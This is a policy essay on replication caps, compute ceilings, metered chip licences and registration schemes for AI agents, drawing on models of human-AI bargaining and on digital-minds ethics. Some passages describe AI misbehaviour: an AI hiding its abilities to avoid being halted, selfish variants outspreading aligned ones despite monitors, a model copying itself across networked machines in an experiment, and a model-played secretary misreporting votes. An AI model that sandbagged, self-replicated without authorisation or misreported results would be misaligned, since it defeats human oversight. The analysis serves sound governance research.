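Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks how long trade would leave people better off than they were before AI. In biology, mutualism is a relationship in which both sides do better than they would without each other. In the model, people and AI systems divide one unit of resources. People need a break-even share to be as well off as before AI, and a minimum share to keep up the work and institutions that the AI relies on. If they get less than this minimum, the AI's output falls to a fraction θ of its full level. θ measures how independent the AI is. At 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at 1 it does not need them.

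If the AI cares nothing for people, both sides can gain from trade only if:

θ < 1 − (the larger of the minimum share and the break-even share)

If AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands, the break-even share in Mohseni's formula for human welfare is one fifth. With a minimum share of one tenth, trade can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.8, meaning that the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without people. The AI's capability does not appear in this condition because greater capability raises its output with and without people in the same proportion.

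Even if some deal would benefit both sides, they may settle on a different one. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only the minimum share of one tenth, if they would be even worse off without a deal. People would accept this peacefully, but their welfare in the formula would be 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI.

Mohseni uses this result to answer the argument from comparative advantage. Comparative advantage means that people add something to what the AI produces, but trade keeps them above their old standard of living only if the value they add exceeds the share of resources they need. Competition between AI systems for human partners can raise people's share, but never above the value they add.

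Even valuable work may not help people who have many competitors. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each group gets only what it would have had if bargaining failed. People have leverage when the AI cannot get what it needs from anyone else. In a computed example, a small elite controls the chips and the supply chain behind them. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else starts to need the AI to care about them much earlier. Limits on computing power could therefore preserve human control over AI and still leave most people without influence. Having more owners would not by itself help people who own nothing the AI needs.

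Once the AI is fully independent, people's welfare depends on how much it cares about them. Mohseni measures this by α, the weight that the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1. When the AI has all the bargaining power, the weight required is:

α = κ ÷ (κ + v)

Here κ is what the AI can produce with a unit of resources, and v is what an extra unit is worth to people at their break-even share. With resources five times as productive in people's hands, v is about 1.8. An AI with κ of 10 would then need a weight of 0.84, and one with κ of 100 would need 0.98. If the productivity of people's resources also rose tenfold, the AI with κ of 100 would need 0.84. The conclusion that alignment must become almost perfect therefore assumes that the AI's use for resources grows faster than people's. Mohseni says this assumption could be false and that the numbers depend on the units chosen for each side's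 welfare.

The model also covers competition among variants of an AI system. If variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, those that leave nothing for people have an advantage. Suppose that aligned variants leave people 20% of their resources, while monitors catch half of the selfish variants and take 30% of theirs. A selfish variant then expects to lose 15%, which is less than an aligned variant gives up, so selfish variants still spread. This result is the most relevant to replication caps because the problem arises through copying. A cap on the total number of copies would not solve it if selfish variants could replace aligned ones within the limit.

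The model assumes but does not prove its most important premise, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. Mohseni notes that AI may continue to depend on people if new tasks for them keep appearing. People would also keep their old standard of living if the AI could get what it wanted without taking land, energy or materials from them. If AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it, and α measures how much those owners care about everyone else. The model can then describe a company that has millions of AI copies and no longer needs employees.

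Mohseni first recommends monitoring how much AI depends on people as well as how capable it is. A government could do this by recording how much of the work of making chips, generating power and repairing data centres still requires human labour. An AI that can write excellent software but cannot replace a failed transformer still depends on electricians. If robots took over such work, people could lose their leverage even if the AI's scores on reasoning tests stayed the same.

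Mohseni also advises people to keep the ability to penalize AI, and to settle binding terms while they can still halt its development. A rule that halts AI solely for being highly capable could backfire, because even an AI that cared about people might hide its abilities to avoid being halted.

### Claims and votes

Copies could also outweigh people without doing any useful work, if they had moral claims or votes. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines this possibility for machine minds whose interests matter morally. Such minds might need far less than people. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a rule that gave resources to whoever gained the most life from them would favour the machines.

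Unlimited copying could dilute a universal basic income. Suppose a country of 50 million people has $1 trillion a year to distribute, or $20,000 each. If 950 million digital minds gain an equal claim, everyone gets $1,000. That might be plenty for a digital mind, but a person could not live on it. Taxing the machines' output would increase the fund, but rapid copying could use up the increase.

If the digital minds in this country had equal votes, they would make up 95% of the electorate. They could decide who receives public money and change property laws. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with a world in which people could make exact copies of themselves. In that world, whoever could afford the most copies would win elections. The two expect constitutions would change to prevent this, perhaps by making the creator share a single vote with all the copies.

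They make a similar comparison for reproduction. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would probably restrict how fast they had children, perhaps by requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child or by issuing a limited number of permits. The same limits on digital minds would be replication caps, although imposing them on people today would violate reproductive freedom. The choice of unit also matters for voting, because if each running instance had a vote, a company could start a million instances of the same saved agent just before an election.

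Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people and digital minds could both do very well if people kept only 0.01% of resources. They expect digital minds to make the economy many orders of magnitude larger, and at 10,000 times its present size, that share would equal everything people have now. The share would be hard to protect, because digital minds would outnumber people and be faster than them. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a supermajority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, but they question whether it is right to design a mind to consent.

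## Caps on the number of AI copies

A legislature could design a replication cap in at least five ways. It could cap the national total, limit the number of copies each owner runs, limit how fast the number of copies grows, require a licence for each copy, or forbid only copying that no person has authorised. Suppose a country has 4 million running copies, and one company runs 1 million of them and wants to run 3 million. The table shows how an example of each rule would affect that company.

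| Rule | Effect on the company |
|---|---|
| A total of 5 million for the country | It can take the million unused permits but has to buy another million from other owners |
| At most 2 million per owner | It stops at 2 million, while other owners can still grow |
| Growth of at most 5% a month | It reaches 1.8 million after a year and 3 million after 23 months |
| A licence for each copy | It grows as far as the regulator allows |
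| A ban on unauthorised copying | None, because its directors can authorise 2 million more |

If the law fixes the total number of AI copies, someone has to decide who gets the permits. Giving existing owners free permits would reward whoever made the most copies before the law passed. An auction would raise public money, but the richest company could buy nearly all the permits. A fixed total meant to prevent concentration of power therefore also needs a limit per owner.

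A limit on how many copies each owner can run does little for wages on its own, because the same number of copies can be spread across more owners. In the earlier wage example, owners ran 38 copies when copying was unlimited. If four owners could each run up to ten, all 38 copies would still run and the wage would still fall to $2.

The limit per owner could also be a share of the total. Suppose no owner may run more than 10% of a country's copies, and one owner runs 5 million out of 20 million. If the others keep their 15 million, this owner has to cut down to about 1.7 million, not 2 million, because each copy it shuts down also reduces the total. With fewer than ten owners, at least one would always be over 10%, so the cap would be unworkable while only three or four companies ran most of the copies.

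A limit on growth gives society time to adjust but does not stop it from continuing. If the limit is a percentage, it also favours large owners. At 5% a month, an owner of a million copies can add 50,000 in the first month, while an owner of a thousand can add 50. A flat allowance of 10,000 new copies a month for every owner would let small companies catch up.

Licensing each copy by hand would be slow. If companies started 10 million copies a day and an official spent one minute on each, the agency would need about 21,000 officials working eight-hour days. The agency would have to issue licences through software or license whole classes of copies at once. Either way, licensing limits the number of copies only if the agency rejects some applications.

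Unlike the other four rules, a ban on unauthorised copying is meant for AI systems that copy themselves against their operators' wishes. It would not limit a company that wants an enormous AI workforce. There is some evidence that AI systems could make such unauthorised copies. Blycha and colleagues report an October 2026 experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. Anthropic had made each machine trivially easy to break into, so the result shows that a model can install and run itself on other machines, but not that it could get past real defences.

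### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The fullest legal design for controlling copies is the registration scheme by Blycha and colleagues described earlier, which they published in November 2026 as the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An agent would enter a register as soon as someone created it. A founding contract would record who created the agent and on what authority, and a mandate would set out what it may do. If the agent later tried to copy itself, the process would run as follows:

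1. Before the copying starts, software called a legal interlock compares the planned copy with the limits in the agent's mandate. The mandate may also require a further approval.
2. If the copy is within the limits, the register adds an entry for it below its creator's entry. The copy gets a mandate of its own, with permissions no wider than its creator's.
3. The copy receives a credential, valid for a set period, which members of the scheme check before they deal with it.
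4. When the copy has finished its task, the operator retires it. If the responsible person withdraws the creator's authority earlier, the credentials of all its copies stop working too.

Even when each agent has a limit, the total number of copies can grow large. If every agent may create ten copies and copying may go three generations deep, one agent can have 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 descendants. The design therefore also includes a mandate that sets combined ceilings for the whole collection of agents.

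Spending limits restrict copying indirectly, because a copy needs computing power, data and often money. If an agent may spend $500 and each copy costs $2 an hour to run, it could run ten copies for 25 hours or 250 copies for one hour. A spending limit therefore restricts the amount of work more than the number of copies. It has no effect on copies that run on the owner's own machines unless the owner charges the agent for using them.

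The software would also react to unusual behaviour. An agent that normally makes two copies a day would lose some of its permissions if it suddenly made fifty, even if its mandate allowed fifty. Registered agents could have a duty to report any unregistered agent they come across.

The legal instruments can make the responsible person liable for everything an unregistered copy does. This would give operators a strong reason to prevent such copies. But operators write the instruments, and they have little reason to accept the liability unless a legislature or their business partners insist. Blycha and colleagues also leave open how a recorded mandate would affect claims by outsiders who never agreed to it. An injured person would first have to prove whose agent made the copy, and an unregistered copy has no register entry linking it to anyone.

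Blycha and colleagues combine several safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one unlawful act in ten, and they fail independently, only one act in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three use the same AI model and miss the same acts, one in ten gets through. The design therefore spreads the safeguards across different models and organisations. Nobody has yet measured how well this works, but Blycha and colleagues plan to run simulations.

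The only sanction against an open-weight model copied onto hardware outside the scheme would be to bar the copy from trading with the scheme's members. This would have a large effect on a copy that had to rent computing power and sell its work, but very little on one that ran on stolen computing power and needed nothing else. Blycha and colleagues want registration to begin before agents become widespread, because an agent created before then has no record of who made it or which copies came from it.

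If a legislature capped the number of agents each company could have, the register would make the cap fairly easy to apply, since it links every agent to a legal person and a regulator could add up each owner's entries. But the cap would apply to the number of registered agents, so a company could still give each agent more work.

Whoever ran the register would gain power of their own, since an agent without a valid entry could hardly do business. Blycha and colleagues want an operator that is independent of AI companies and owes duties to a court or regulator. They also suggest that a standards body could take over the technical protocols, which one company, Nooriam, currently maintains.

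### Limits that organisations set for themselves

A company or public agency can limit its own agents without a new law. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, lists replicating agent populations among the failures such organisations should consider. It distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can change the whole system on its own authority. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

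A cap on the number of agents is easiest to apply when they all run on one organization's own servers. An insurer in this position can set its servers to accept no more than 500 agents. In a shared marketplace, it would need the other members to agree to a common limit, and on the open internet it could not limit how many agents it met. An internal cap helps prevent accidental runaway copying, but it is a poor check on the insurer's own power because the managers who set it can raise it.

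The cap could depend on how many agents people can supervise. In the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, agents refer difficult decisions to a responsible person, and the collection's mandate limits how often they may do so. If they exceed that limit, the software narrows what the agents may do or suspends further copying until the person has caught up. If each agent refers two decisions a week and the person can review 200 a week, the limit is 100 agents.

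The managers could get around this limit by letting agents make more decisions themselves. If each agent referred only one decision a month, the same person could supervise more than 800 agents. The architecture includes a component that learns from the person's past decisions so that fewer cases need review. A cap based on human supervision would therefore have to specify which decisions a person must make.

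### A cap drafted by language models

AI models wrote the most specific text for a limit on copying. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models write constitutions for an imaginary nation of AI agents. One clause lets an agent use at most 2% of its computing power for self-replication in any 24 hours. Any replication beyond "routine maintenance" also needs approval from at least 70% of the agents that serve as "resource-stewards".

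Ricaud and Galushko ran 40 sessions in April 2026 with six model families. In each session, a single model played all the characters: five debaters with different outlooks, such as an idealist and a libertarian, and a secretary. Half the sessions also had an authoritarian opponent. The debaters wrote proposals separately, reacted to one another's proposals without knowing who had written them, and gave final arguments. The secretary then drafted a constitution, and the debaters voted on each clause.

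The sessions produced 627 clauses. Ricaud and Galushko used software to measure how far each clause's wording was from two collections of human law. One contained 187 national constitutions and three human rights texts, and the other contained five texts on digital rights and AI regulation. Only the replication clause was extremely distant from both.

The measure responds to vocabulary as well as ideas, so a distant text is not necessarily a good one. Ricaud and Galushko themselves describe the clause as a quota on a permitted activity with a licensing threshold, and both are familiar in human law.

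It is also unclear whether the quota covers only the act of copying or also the computing power that the copies run on. If it covers only copying, 2% of a day is about 29 minutes, enough to copy a one-terabyte model twice at the speed used earlier. If the agent and every copy each made two more copies a day, there would be 59,049 agents after ten days, provided there were enough machines and the copying passed as routine maintenance. If the quota also covers running the copies, all of an agent's copies together would have to share a fiftieth of its computing power, which would allow hardly any growth.

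The approval rule has a similar weakness. With 100 stewards, any 31 could block a request. But the clause does not define how an agent becomes a steward, and if copies qualify, an agent with enough copies could use their votes to approve its own requests. People have no vote under the clause, so in a society that adopted it, AI systems alone would decide how many AI systems there are.

The clause gives no reason for choosing 2%. Another clause from the study calls for agents to donate 2% of their idle computing power, also measured over 24 hours, so 2% may just be what models tend to produce when they need a small percentage.

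The study cannot show that AI agents want to limit their own numbers or would obey such a limit. Ricaud and Galushko explicitly asked for "red lines", and one model cast all the votes, so the votes were not independent. The authoritarian opponent voted for every clause in two of the six model families. The secretary also misreported some votes.

The study does show that models can produce legal ideas for people to develop. One is a quota on growth combined with collective approval, and a legislature could replace the stewards with a public body. Most of the development work would be on the institutions. For example, only 18 of the 86 clauses about ending an agent's existence specified who was allowed to do it.

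### A criminal ban, and the law today

A legislature could also make it a crime to build AI systems that copy themselves. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, describes laws that would treat self-aware or self-replicating machines as contraband. This is one of four possible legal responses he presents to superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in almost every field), and he does not recommend it over the others. The other three would reserve legal personality for people and their institutions, let AI systems act for people without becoming legal persons, or coordinate rules through an international charter.

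Chesterman gives human cloning and biological and chemical weapons as examples of existing red lines. He also warns that prohibition may drive a technology underground or offshore, and that a ban would need international cooperation and verification.

Such a law would need to define self-replication carefully. A literal ban on self-replicating machines would cover the many ordinary AI agents that already start more instances of their own model to share a task. The offence would make more sense if it applied only to systems designed to copy their weights onto computers their operator does not control. This narrower ban would not limit how many copies a company runs on computers it controls.

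Legislators have gone further with registration than with limits on the number of copies. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of certain high-risk AI systems must register themselves and each system in an EU database before they put it on the market. Blycha and colleagues point out that this database records a system's existence and provider, but does not control what the system does when it runs. A provider could register one system and run a million instances of it. Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents, which could help a regulator count them.

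Blycha and colleagues also compare several academic and commercial proposals for registering agents. In Kevin Werbach's scheme, full registration would require a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee that covers possible harm. If the bond were $1,000 per agent, the owner of a million agents would have to put up $1 billion. That might slow copying, but the richest companies could afford it most easily.

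None of the registration schemes that Blycha and colleagues compare, enacted or proposed, limits the number of copies. They did not search every country's statutes for a cap, so some jurisdiction may have enacted one.

### Stronger copies, lost work and foreign rivals

If the law limits the number of copies, owners will want each copy to do more. In the earlier wage example, a cap of ten copies kept the wage at $30, and the owners made $280 an hour in profit. Suppose they can also run a stronger copy that does the work of two people and costs $6 an hour. Without a cap, nobody would use it, because two ordinary copies do the same work for $4. With the cap, ten strong copies do the work of twenty people. The wage falls to $20 and the owners' profit rises to $340.

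The cap still has an effect in this example, since the wage would be $2 without it. But it loses some of its benefit, and it rewards companies for building more capable systems, which may be harder to control.

A regulator could respond by weighting the permits. A model with ten times as many active parameters could require ten permits per instance instead of one, so 100 permits would cover either 100 smaller instances or ten larger ones. Faster instances could need more permits too. With enough such adjustments, the permits would measure computing power, and the legislature might do better to limit that directly.

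A cap also prevents useful work that extra copies would have done. A hospital might want a thousand more instances to read scans, and a research institute might want ten thousand to look for new drugs. If the permits are tradable, they go to whoever pays the most. The most profitable work is not always the most valuable to society, so an advertising company could outbid the hospital. The regulator could set aside permits for medicine, research and emergencies, but every company would then have a reason to describe its work as research.

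A limit per owner would cause much less loss of this kind. If the hospital's supplier had reached its limit, the hospital could buy from another supplier. The loss would be serious only if one company's model was far better than the rest, and that is also when a limit on its owner would matter most. A legislature that mainly fears one dominant company therefore has good reason to choose a limit per owner. If it mainly wants to protect wages, it would need a fixed total and have to accept the lost output.

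Foreign competition is a harder problem because a country that capped its own companies could lose business to countries without caps. Blycha and colleagues expect strict licensing to have that effect on AI development. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also warn against rules so burdensome that the most ethically concerned countries and companies fall behind, and they would prefer several countries to act together.

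Applying the cap to everyone who sells in the country is part of the answer. Under the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an agent from any provider would have to meet the registering country's terms before acting there, even if its computers were elsewhere. A foreign company selling AI accountants to domestic firms would then need permits, as a domestic company would.

This would work for services that agents provide directly but not for goods, because a country could hardly check how many AI copies had helped design an imported car. It also would not affect a foreign army. Countries could sign a treaty that takes effect only once all the leading AI powers have joined, but each would need a way to verify that the others were complying.

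The purpose of the cap also affects how much foreign rivals matter. A cap meant to keep one company from dominating a country's government can succeed even if other countries have no cap. A cap meant to protect wages is weaker on its own, because cheap imports made with unlimited AI copies would compete with domestic workers.

### Whether copies could have a right to reproduce

If some AI systems have interests that matter morally, they might have an interest in copying themselves, and a cap would frustrate it. Most liberal societies would regard a legal limit on how many children people can have as a serious violation of freedom.

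Bostrom and Shulman think that freedom of reproduction would have to be adapted for AI systems with superhuman abilities to reproduce. They compare this with campaign finance laws, which may restrict the political speech of billionaires and corporations even though everyone has a right to free speech. They offer all their propositions very tentatively.

Bostrom and Shulman's reasons go beyond the dilution of votes and basic incomes discussed earlier. Human parents usually care about their children, but a company that creates digital minds for profit may not care about them at all. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the law must prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives. They also think a mind's consent is not always enough. An unusually compliant mind could agree to copy itself repeatedly for employers who want compliant workers, which would create an enormous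 exploited underclass.

"Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society" holds that a digital mind with the same abilities and the same conscious experience as a person has the same moral status. The two need not have the same rules for reproduction, because a digital mind is much easier to copy. The paper also suggests that copies made through illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds, which would remove a reason for making them. That seems hard on the copies, who did not choose how they came to exist. Penalizing whoever made them would be fairer where the law could reach that person.

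The essay *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues that if the law protects digital minds from abuse, a country can contain only so many before the state can no longer uphold those protections. Copying a mind may take far fewer resources than protecting it. If a state had 500 inspectors and each could check on 2,000 minds a year, it could protect a million. A company that created ten million would leave most of them without protection.

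The essay also argues that a government is illegitimate if it upholds the rights of only a small part of the population it governs, and that a state could soon be in that position if it let a developer mass-produce digital minds on its territory.

The argument from state capacity supports a cap that changes over time. Bostrom and Shulman imagine digital minds working as inspectors. They would have full access to a computer, report any crime, and then discard their memories of everything private. A state could also copy these inspectors, which would increase the number of minds it could protect. It would still need a way to make sure the inspectors were honest, and the inspectors would need protection too.

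The right to reproduce also looks weaker when a company claims it. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* notes that some of the moral grounds for human reproductive rights do not extend to developers who want to create digital minds. Laws that force or forbid childbearing interfere with a person's body and family life, but a company that wants another million instances has neither at stake. Its claim is closer to a property claim. An AI system that wanted a copy of itself for its own sake would have a stronger case, if it had moral status.

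The essay suggests that minimal governance aimed at preventing the creation of digital minds might be preferable in the near term. That would cap the number of digital minds at zero, while systems without moral status could multiply freely. The cap would be difficult to apply because there is no agreed test for which systems have moral status. Bostrom and Shulman similarly thought in 2023 that calls for government regulation of digital minds were premature because too little was known.

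If a country that already had 12 million digital minds adopted a cap of 10 million, deleting the other 2 million could be a grave wrong. A fairer law would restrict only new copies, or let owners pause and store the surplus. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers preserve enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of a system's running costs on this may be reasonable.

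## Limits on the computing power and speed of AI systems

Using faster or stronger copies to get around a limit is harder with a compute throttle than with a replication cap. But the idea of a compute throttle covers at least five measures, which affect different owners. All five are still proposals as rules for a country's own AI developers.

| Measure | What it slows | Whom it binds | Concentration it can reduce |
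|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on one training run | The development of larger models | The few developers that can afford such runs | One developer's or state's lead in capability, and the power of AI systems themselves |
| A ceiling on running capacity | The total work of an owner's copies | The companies and states with the most chips | A huge AI workforce under one command |
| A speed limit on a single system | Each system's work, but not the total | Anyone whose advantage depends on speed | The power of AI systems to act before people can respond |
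| A metered licence | Nothing, until someone refuses to renew it | Everyone who runs the licensed chips | The power of one licence holder that abuses it |
| A temporary cut in everyone's compute | Nearly all large-scale AI at once | All owners of industrial AI chips | The power of AI systems, but not one company's share |

### Ceilings on training

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposed a worldwide ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for training an AI system. The paper addresses the British AI Safety Summit of 2023, and its figures date from that year. Above a second, lower threshold, developers would have to show regulators that their systems were acceptably safe. Above the ceiling, only a new international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could develop AI.

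Miotti described 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The ceiling would therefore have banned new models trained with a tenth of the computation used for one already on sale. Developers have since trained more than 30 models at GPT-4's scale.

MAGIC would adjust the ceiling as algorithms improved. If the ceiling were too high, others could build AGI outside MAGIC. Miotti twice warns of this danger but mistakenly says it would arise if the ceiling were too low.

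Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposes a ceiling a thousand times higher. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*, would limit all the computing that goes into a model's output to 10^27 FLOP. The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the limit, and would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries. A new international agency could later raise or lower the limit. US law has never imposed such a limit. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, only required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP.

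The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* propose a total that includes the computing power used to prepare the data, train the model and fine-tune it. If a developer distils a small model from a large one, the large model's training counts too, which solves one of the hard cases for replication caps. But trial models do not count if people examined and discarded them, so a developer could spend several times 10^27 FLOP on trials and still keep its final model under the limit. AI companies use a great deal of computing power on such trials to learn which training methods work best, as Josh You of Epoch AI explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

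The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of Aguirre's limit of 10^27. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling in just over five months, so someone may already have passed the limit. The LessWrong forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for an Anthropic model that is "probably Mythos 5", but this is a guess. Developers often keep the figure secret, as noted in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a RAND Forecasting Initiative question about whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

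A fixed compute ceiling affects more developers every year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

A training ceiling can reduce concentration by letting rivals catch up with a leader that has reached it. The leader might still stay ahead through better methods, because the amount of training is only a rough guide to capability. Transformer reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

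An exemption can also create a new concentration of power. Under Miotti's plan, MAGIC would have the only models above the ceiling. Miotti expects this to end the race between companies and put advanced AI under democratic oversight. That depends on who governs MAGIC. If a few governments controlled it, they would have a capability that no company or other state could lawfully match.

### Why a training ceiling leaves copies alone

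A developer trains a model once, but each copy needs computing power for as long as it runs. A training ceiling does not limit the computing power used to run copies, and it may even free chips for that purpose. Suppose a company uses 70,000 chips for training and 30,000 for running its models. A new ceiling makes its largest training runs illegal, so it now needs only 20,000 chips for training. It can use the other 50,000 to run its models, which allows about 2.7 times as many copies as before.

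Even the training that Aguirre's limit allows requires enough chips to run a very large AI workforce. A cluster that performs 10^27 FLOP in 90 days averages about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP per second. In the earlier cluster example, an instance that produced 50 tokens per second needed 10^13 FLOP per second. At that rate, the training cluster could run nearly 13 million instances once training ends, before accounting for memory limits.

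A training ceiling would not protect workers from models below it that could do their jobs. In *Close the Gates* (2023), an earlier version of his essay, Aguirre expected even systems within the limits to be very disruptive, though manageable with good governance. To limit the AI workforce, a legislature would also have to restrict inference.

### Ceilings on running capacity

A ceiling on running capacity limits the total FLOP per second an owner may use, however the owner divides them among instances. If each instance uses 10^13 FLOP per second to produce 50 tokens per second, a ceiling of 10^19 would allow a million instances. The owner could still get more work done by using a more efficient model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

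Aguirre also proposes limiting inference to 10^20 FLOP per second, but for each AI system instead of each owner. The regulator would divide the computing used to produce an output by the time since the system's previous output. It would add together the computing of a thousand agents if they all contributed to one output, but count each agent separately if they worked separately.

This limit is high enough to allow a single coordinated system of ten million instances like those in the example. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total inference capacity in autumn 2025 works out to about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. OpenAI would have exceeded the limit only if it had used nearly all of that capacity, which instead served many separate customers, for one system.

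Aguirre designed the limit to prevent superintelligence, and it may suit that purpose, but it would not stop a company from building a large workforce out of many separate systems. A legislature that wanted to prevent this would have to count all of an owner's systems together.

His plan also gives developers a reason to stay well below both limits. It would make companies strictly liable for harm caused by highly capable, general and autonomous AI, which means that a victim would not have to prove fault. Systems would be exempt if they stayed below lower thresholds, set at no more than a tenth of the limits, or at most 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP per second for inference. A company could exceed these thresholds if it accepted the risk of paying for any harm.

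### Speed limits on a single system

A speed limit restricts how quickly one system may work, however much computing power its owner has. Epoch AI's calculation of digital workers puts a person's speed at about eight tokens per second. If the law set that as the maximum for an AI agent, a chain of reasoning a million tokens long would take about 35 hours, compared with less than three hours at 100 tokens per second.

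A speed limit would have little effect on work that a company can divide. A law firm with a million contracts to check could replace each fast agent with twelve slow ones and finish on the same day. The limit would matter more when each step depends on the one before, or when the first to act wins, as in a cyberattack or a financial market. It therefore gives people time to notice what a system is doing and respond, but it does not prevent a patient owner from building a large workforce of AI agents.

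A speed limit would work better combined with a replication cap. An owner limited to a million copies, each producing at most eight tokens per second, could produce no more than eight million tokens per second. Neither rule alone would cap total output, and even both together would leave owners free to use a larger model for each token.

Aguirre suggests enforcing a speed limit through the chips. Each chip could connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit how many could work together on one task.

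### Licences that run out

Under a metered licence, a chip performs a fixed amount of work and then stops until it receives permission to continue. The licence could cover a number of hours, FLOP or tokens. At 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second, the speed of the cluster in the earlier example, a licence for 10^25 FLOP would last just under four days. Metered licences have some commercial precedent, since IBM and Intel sell servers with extra capacity that customers pay to unlock.

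A metered licence does not slow an AI system as long as the licensor keeps renewing it. Its main advantage is that the licensor can stop one user without stopping the others. If a company used its AI systems to take over a government's computers, the licensor could let the company's licence lapse within days, without sending anyone to the data centre.

But the licensor would gain that power over everybody. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that by default the licensor, which he calls the governor, would be the company that sells the chips. Nvidia could then decide which AI companies stayed in business. Aguirre concedes that if a national government held the power instead, the system would look a lot like nationalised computing power. He still considers this much safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies.

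The licence could require signatures from several governors, such as any three of five. A single governor could then neither shut down a company that the other four supported nor keep one running alone.

The law would also have to specify who receives the licence when one company rents chips from another. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Google and Microsoft. Google also develops competing models. If it held the licence for the chips that Anthropic rents and that licence were reduced, Google would choose whose work to cut.

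### A temporary cut in everyone's compute

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in *d/acc* (2025) that the world should be able to cut its available compute by 90–99% for one or two years if nearly superintelligent AI began to act in ways that risked catastrophe. He prefers to rely on liability for harm, and offers the cut as a stronger measure in case liability is not enough.

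In the most advanced version of the proposal, every industrial AI chip would contain a part that lets it run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so the bodies could authorise either every chip or none. Consumer hardware would be exempt, so the target is a 90–99% cut in computing power rather than a complete stop.

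If global computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a 90% cut would undo about two and a half years of growth, and a 99% cut would undo almost five. Because AI agents have also become more efficient, the 90% cut would undo only about a year and a half of growth in the capacity to run them. Buterin claims that a year of emergency work could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency, but he gives no evidence.

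The all-or-nothing design is meant to prevent governments from exempting themselves. Buterin expects any ordinary safety law to exempt the country's own military and the companies that work closely with it, although he considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe. Because the signatures work for every chip, nobody could keep an army's data centre running while the others stopped. The same design would also prevent anyone from keeping a hospital's data centre running. Since the chips need all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could halt them by refusing to sign.

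Buterin contrasts his plan with one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which the United States would win a decisive lead in AI and then essentially force China to limit its computing power. Buterin would rather limit every country equally. This would prevent one state from using the limit against another, but a company or country with a quarter of the world's industrial compute would still have a quarter when the chips restarted.

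Hidden chips would matter far more during a cut in computing power. Suppose the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s and a 99% cut left 200,000 running. A state that had secretly kept another 200,000 running would have half of the total compute in use.

In an emergency, Miotti's plan would also let regulators act more selectively by ordering a company to stop one training run or withdraw one model. They would practise this every few months. In one suggested drill, the government and OpenAI would take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Such an order is less disruptive than a worldwide cut, but it relies on the company to obey.

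### Absolute ceilings and share caps

A limit on each company's total compute may be an absolute number or a share of all compute. Suppose the law lets a company own at most 100 units. If one company owns 100 and all the others together own 11, the first complies while holding 90% of the total. A share cap of 20% would forbid this and require at least five owners.

An absolute ceiling stops the largest owners from adding compute, whereas a share cap lets every company double its compute in a year as long as the others do the same. A share cap therefore does little to slow AI or protect wages. Its purpose is to prevent one owner from becoming dominant.

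According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly 25% of the world's AI compute. To meet a 20% cap, it would have to sell about 1 million of these to other companies or switch off about 1.25 million, since switching chips off also lowers the world total.

A 20% cap on the computing power a company may use, rather than own, would probably not have restricted OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating then, so the cap would have allowed each developer 3.2 million. It also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total. A legislature would need a lower cap on use to restrict AI developers, and a cap on ownership to restrict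 cloud companies.

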